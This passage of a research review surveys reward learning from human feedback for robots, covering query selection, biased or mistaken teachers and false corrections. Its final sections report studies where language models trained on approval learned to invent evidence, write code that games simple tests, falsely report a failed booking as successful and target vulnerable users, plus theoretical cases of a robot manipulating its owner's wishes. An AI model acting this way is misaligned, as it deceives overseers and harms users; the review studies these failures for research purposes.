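An informative question is useless if the owner ignores it, so Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider how likely the owner is to answer as well as the burden of answering. Their algorithm learns which side effects a robot should avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It can choose from seven forms of feedback, including corrections, rankings, approvals with a note of how serious each problem is, and recordings of where a person looks.

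Unlike INQUIRE, the algorithm also chooses which situations to ask about. It groups similar situations, then asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. If it was wrong about vases on carpets, for example, it asks about more of them. It rates each form of feedback partly on earlier answers, and gives a bonus to forms it has rarely received so that it doesn't settle on one too soon.

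In four simulated tasks, this approach caused about as few side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. The alternatives included always using the form that took the person the least effort, always using the one the person was most likely to answer, and choosing forms based on the person's estimated β.

The best order differed between tasks. One form of feedback asks the teacher for a safe action in each situation and marks the robot's action as unsafe if it differs from the teacher's. Using this form before corrections caused fewer side effects when a robot had to push a box, but using it after corrections worked better when the robot had to avoid vases. These results don't contradict the theorem about demonstrations, because here the robot chooses what to ask in both forms. They suggest that no fixed order will work best on every task when a robot can ask several kinds of question.

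Most of the feedback was simulated, though one game used recordings of people's play and eye movements. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how burdensome each form of feedback is for the person and how likely they are to answer, which would take time to learn. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, each participant gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons for practice goals, in a session of about 45 minutes. Someone who wants a robot to lay the table may not be willing to give that much practice feedback before it can choose well between forms.

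### Trying it with real teachers

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) tested the approach with 11 people, who taught a simulated agent to land a spacecraft and to arrange toppings on a pizza. In each session, the agent asked 10 questions and chose among the four forms that INQUIRE uses, based only on expected information gain.

The study compared two versions of the agent. One learned how much weight to give each feature, such as the spacecraft's speed or the space between toppings. The other also learned the best value of each feature. In the household example, the first would learn that distance from the edge is important, while the second would also learn that the owner wants the glasses 20 cm away. Both versions did well with pizzas. In the lander task, the second did better, while the first seemed to get worse as the session went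 on.

The study shows that people can work with an agent that keeps changing the form of its questions. It can't show that changing forms helps, because both versions did so, and the simulations give some reason to doubt it. In the harder version of the pizza task, demonstrations alone worked at least as well as a mix chosen by the agent whenever the agent and the simulated teacher represented the reward in the same way. Callaghan argues that this result doesn't justify using only demonstrations, since it ignores the teacher's effort and frustration. Still, it is a good reason to test any system that chooses among forms against one that asks only for demonstrations.

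The simulations also showed that the agent's model of the reward affects which form of feedback it asks for. In the pizza task, the version that learned only how much each feature mattered asked mostly for demonstrations. The version that also learned the best values typically started with demonstrations and then moved to comparisons. The most informative form of feedback therefore depends partly on the learner, and it can change when a developer redesigns the reward model, even if the task and the teacher stay the same.

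### What people choose for themselves

A developer could also let people choose the form of feedback they give. In *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), 44 people taught a simulated robot a complex task using several techniques, and their teaching styles varied considerably. A single fixed form would probably have frustrated some of them.

People may save the more laborious forms of feedback for when they need them. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five people trained a real two-armed robot for tasks at a grocery checkout. They could re-rank the movements it suggested or physically guide its arm to improve one. On average, they re-ranked three times and guided the arm twice per task, and were satisfied after five and a half minutes. Re-ranking was popular for the easier tasks. Five people are too few to show a general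 pattern, but the study shows that a robot can accept both forms and let the teacher choose.

People don't necessarily follow the order the algorithms favour. Hilpert and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christofi and colleagues in which people tended to give praise and criticism earlier than demonstrations. That may be the natural way to start with a robot that is already moving. The finding doesn't contradict the theorem about order, which compares demonstrations with questions the robot chooses. But a robot that waits for its owner to demonstrate first may have to ask for a demonstration.

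A study by Hilpert and colleagues suggests why people switch between forms of feedback. Thirty-four people watched videos of robots learning and described how they would help, giving 204 answers in total. The researchers organised these answers into a framework called TOSS, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is something the teacher notices, such as a robot wandering aimlessly. The objective is what the teacher wants to change, and the signal is how they try to change it. The strategy is the teacher's broader approach, such as coaching the robot, redesigning it or leaving it alone.

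Different problems seem to call for different forms of feedback. If a robot wanders aimlessly, the teacher may decide that it hasn't learned its goal, and then state the goal or demonstrate the task. If the robot roughly succeeds but moves imprecisely, praise or a small correction makes more sense. If so, the robot can infer what kind of problem the teacher thinks it has from the form of feedback the teacher chooses.

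These links are still hypotheses. One researcher coded most of the answers, although colleagues reviewed the results. Hilpert and colleagues say the framework needs larger studies in which people teach a robot that responds.

The answers contained five kinds of signal: judgements, corrective advice, demonstrations, information about the task or surroundings, and deliberately holding back. INQUIRE's options leave out two of these, since it can't accept a statement such as "the vases are furniture, so go around them" and doesn't treat silence as an answer. The five don't include comparisons, possibly because participants watched only one robot at a time. People may rarely volunteer a comparison even when it would help, because they don't know which two movements the robot can't choose between. The robot can identify them, so comparisons are probably the form of feedback it most needs to ask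 for.

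## What happens when the algorithm is wrong about the teacher?

An algorithm that corrects for a teacher's habits can do worse than one that ignores them if it gets the habits wrong. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, SABL usually failed when it mistook a punishment-focused teacher for a reward-focused one. More data fixes some of these errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate what a person wants from how the person errs.

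### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose an owner always puts the glasses at the back of the table, and the robot can predict this perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann split any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. At least three such explanations fit the owner's behaviour.

| The owner's planner | Reward for the back | Reward for the edge | What the owner does | Where the owner wants the glass |
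|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Uses the back | At the back |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Uses the back | At the edge |
| Ignores the reward | Any number | Any number | Uses the back | Could be either |

A second kitchen with wine glasses can reveal how an owner feels about wine glasses, but it can't show which of the three explanations is right. An owner who always does the opposite of what they want will do so in every kitchen, and all three explanations will still predict the same behavior. A robot that guesses can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the robot does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could ever lose.

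The opposite explanation isn't always absurd. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from her cards that she is ahead. Or perhaps she hopes to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which reward she has, but only to an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

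Comparisons have the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a choice with three unknowns:

log-odds of choosing A over B = attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default

The default is the person's leaning towards one option before thinking about it. Suppose attention is 1 and an owner picks recording A 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. The owner may prefer A by 1 and have no default, have no preference and a default of 1 towards A, or prefer B by 1 and have a default of 2 towards A. A thousand more answers would confirm the 73% but wouldn't show which of the three is true.

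### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, a natural response is to pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the owner puts glasses at the back but leaves them near the edge whenever the phone rings. A very short program can encode the assumption that the owner wants whatever they do, which implies that they want glasses near the edge during phone calls. A sensible explanation has to add that phone calls distract people, and by how much. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the owner's behaviour, and the three in the table add almost nothing to that minimum, so they are among the simplest available.

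Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pick the lowest number takes only two small changes to the program.

The proof requires a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full model of human error would need thousands of details like that. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the details aren't all in the data.

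They conclude that an algorithm needs some assumptions about what people tend to want, or about what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions.

### Two assumptions that make learning possible

One reasonable assumption is that people are nearly rational. Another is that the algorithm knows their goals on some tasks, as in the practice sessions that Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate β. Economists make the second assumption too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Knowing these payoffs makes it easier to work out what the server believes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a 2017 study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they don't want to hit obstacles.

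In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested both assumptions with 12 simulated demonstrators on small grids. One demonstrator was perfect. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead or underestimated the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also chose their actions with some randomness.

A neural network learned each demonstrator's planner. In the version with known goals, it learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other version, it first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations. The table shows the share of the available reward an agent earned by following the inferred rewards.

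| What the algorithm assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is perfect | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator is nearly rational, and the network learns the rest | 85–86% |
| The goals are known on some tasks | 89.5% |

Learning the biases therefore gained about 5 to 10 percentage points over the usual assumption of random errors. When the researchers removed the near-rational starting point, the average fell below 3%. Yet one of these versions was the best at predicting what the perfect demonstrator would do after the walls moved, with 72% accuracy compared with 64% or less for the other methods. It had learned to predict behaviour well while learning almost nothing about the goal, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

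The neural network also did worse than an exact planning algorithm with every demonstrator that made no random errors, even the biased ones. With the perfect demonstrator, the exact algorithm earned 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. But the exact algorithm earned less than 9% with two of the demonstrators that did make random errors, so it isn't a safe default. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

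All the demonstrators were programs, and each used the same planner on every grid. But a person may think further ahead about money than about food, in which case knowing their goals on one task would do little to help predict their mistakes on another.

An algorithm that models a teacher's bias correctly can sometimes learn more from a biased teacher than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they value more. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

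### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a teacher will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the effect can be very large. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm expects, but whose true reward is very far from the one the algorithm infers.

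A small error in the model of the teacher can matter a lot if it falls on the exact behavior the algorithm observes. Suppose an owner puts a glass 20.3 cm from the edge of a table, and the robot's model predicts that owners who care about safety often put glasses around there. Suppose also that, unknown to the robot, owners who don't care about safety are unusually likely to choose exactly 20.3 cm. Because this quirk affects such a narrow strip of the table, the model is almost right about how people use the table as a whole but badly wrong about the one position the robot saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

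They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the teacher model

The model error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's real ones. The number c describes how steadily the probability of each action responds to changes in the reward. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.1, the reward error is at most 0.4, and halving the model error halves that limit.

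The result holds only if c is above zero. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. They also assume that a single reward function fits best, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

**Lowering the upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.** The result is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a model that predicts people better can still lead to worse conclusions. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted teacher, Hong and colleagues bound the model error in terms of how much the teacher discounts later rewards. If a reward keeps 99% of its value per step in the robot's model but the teacher acts as if it keeps 90%, the bound on the model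 error is 720 with four actions and rewards between −1 and 1.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and a lunar lander game, simulated teachers misjudged the controls, acted short-sightedly or were still learning, and small errors in the model of the teacher led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of the intended landing spot became more accurate as the model shifted from near-perfect flying towards the way these people flew. But this test pooled all ten people and required inferring only one number, so it provides little evidence about learning an individual's habits or about a reward with many parts.

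### Options the teacher never considered

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion if the teacher overlooked an option, just as it can if the robot's arm couldn't reach one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye and they don't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

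The damage depends on how the two sets of options differ. Suppose a tray blocks most of the table, so the owner can put a glass only 2 cm or 5 cm from the edge, and chooses 5 cm. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the owner likes glasses further in and a 50% probability that the owner likes them near the edge. Each centimetre in the preferred direction is worth 0.1, and β = 1.

| Options the robot thinks the owner had | Belief that the owner likes glasses further in |
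|---|---|
| 2 and 5 cm (correct) | 57% |
| 2, 5, 20 and 30 cm | 13% |
| 5, 20 and 30 cm | 7% |

In the last row, the owner's best available choice is the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot becomes confident of the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated demonstrations on grids containing lava. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's list included a best option that the person didn't have and left out some that the person did. It was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus some the person didn't have. When the robot's list and the person's real options both included the best option, and one set contained the other, the mistakes cancelled out on average.

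The researchers suggest giving the robot a list of options that is too long rather than too short. The table shows that this helps only a little when the extra options are much better than the real ones. The same problem appeared in their test of a realistic bias, where a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also imagined one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. That extra route led the robot to infer the wrong reward. A robot that could see the tray or ask about it would avoid the problem.

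### Teachers respond to the learning they think they see

Even a correct model of a teacher can go out of date, because teachers adjust to the learner. Workers who trained virtual dogs praised a step from a dog that was performing badly and criticised the same step from a better one. The teacher's habits therefore depend partly on the algorithm that measures them.

In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) point out that people respond to the learning they perceive, which may differ from the learning that happens. They propose a scale for how closely a robot's updates follow the teaching. It runs from never updating, to updating once after the whole session, to updating after each attempt or part of a task, to updating continuously. Researchers place each system on the scale twice, once for what the robot does and once for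 what the teacher can see.

They applied the scale to 20 earlier papers. In some of these studies, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted movements and gaze made it look attentive. People still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing when demonstrating. In another study, the robot changed position between demonstrations but didn't learn from them until later, and people began to put more value on showing it varied examples.

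Conversely, a robot may update constantly while its behaviour changes too little for anyone to notice, so the teacher repeats a lesson the robot has already learned. An algorithm that treats repetition as new evidence would then become overconfident.

This preliminary review covered papers from one reference list and included no new experiment. The systems differed in many ways besides timing, so the review can't show how much timing mattered. It does suggest that developers should record what the teacher could see when giving each piece of feedback.

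A wrong estimate can even produce behaviour that seems to confirm it. Suppose a robot infers that its owner is punishment-focused, so it treats silence as approval. The owner is actually silent to give the robot time to work things out. The robot keeps repeating its mistakes, so the owner loses patience and starts criticising it, as a punishment-focused teacher would.

### When the teacher's correction is false

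Adapting to a teacher can also mean not accepting what they say. An owner who corrects an agent by saying the saltshaker is in the cabinet may be misremembering. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, built a program called GAVA that can accept such a correction, reject it, check for itself or ask the speaker about it.

GAVA compares the expected penalty for each response. In the main tests, the penalty was 6 for a wrong decision, 1.75 for a question and 1 for each action in the simulated house. If a claim is 50% likely to be true, accepting it has an expected penalty of 3, so it is worth taking an action or two to check. At 95%, the expected penalty is only 0.3, less than the penalty for a single action, so checking is not worthwhile.

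In one run, the simulated speaker said the saltshaker was in a cabinet. GAVA opened the cabinet, found a glass bottle and a plate, and rejected the claim. It treats an object as missing from a place only after seeing a complete list of what is there.

The researchers used training data on where objects usually are to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. With these estimates, GAVA made four errors in 340 situations and four in another 308. In the second set, a version that relied on the estimates without checking or asking made 32 errors. GAVA also used less effort on actions and questions than a version that always checked. It wasn't clearly better than a version that could ask the speaker but never look, so the study doesn't show that looking is better than asking.

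The test was text-only and had no human participants. Half of the corrections were false by design, which is probably a much higher share than a real owner would give. Every method finished every task, so false corrections delayed the work but caused no lasting harm.

GAVA can settle a dispute because the cabinet provides evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. But looking in a cabinet can't show a robot where its owner wants the glasses. If the robot rejects "put them by the edge" as a mistake, it is relying entirely on its assumptions about the owner, which may be wrong in all the ways described above. The robot should usually ask the owner, and might mention the daughter when it does.

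### Learners that influence their teachers

A learner can try to earn its teacher's approval by doing better work or by making the teacher easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an ordinary training objective can lead to the second. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, then gains 100 for each later one because he now wants them. A system that adds up Bob's ratings therefore has a positive total by the third step.

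Using only Bob's original wishes removes this incentive, but if Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the system will keep showing them to him and may prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Each either allowed influence that people would probably object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

A learner's doubt about what a person wants doesn't necessarily protect that person either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner may gamble on an unlikely reward function if it is easy enough to satisfy. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 5 by serving its owner's present wishes. If it talks the owner into wanting an empty table instead, it gets 10 if the new wish counts and 4.8 if only the original wishes do. With a 10% chance that the new wish counts, persuasion has an expected reward of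 5.32, which is more than the robot gets by serving the present wishes.

These examples are theoretical. A learner can also win undeserved approval without changing anyone's wishes, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to reflect human judgement. 35 freelancers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program.

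Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, by 24 points in one of the question-answering tests and by 18 points for programs. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. For the programs, though, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests, which they chose to imitate how the students checked code. The models were also small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

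Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found more extreme behaviour with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added before ChatGPT's sycophantic update. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

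In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to target them and gave the others appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than they might be in real life. Still, a model that has learned how each person gives feedback may already have what it needs to identify vulnerable users.

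The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

An average approval rate would hide harm to 2% of users, so developers need to look separately at the people who approve most readily. They also need evidence other than the user's reaction, such as whether the airline has a record of the booking.
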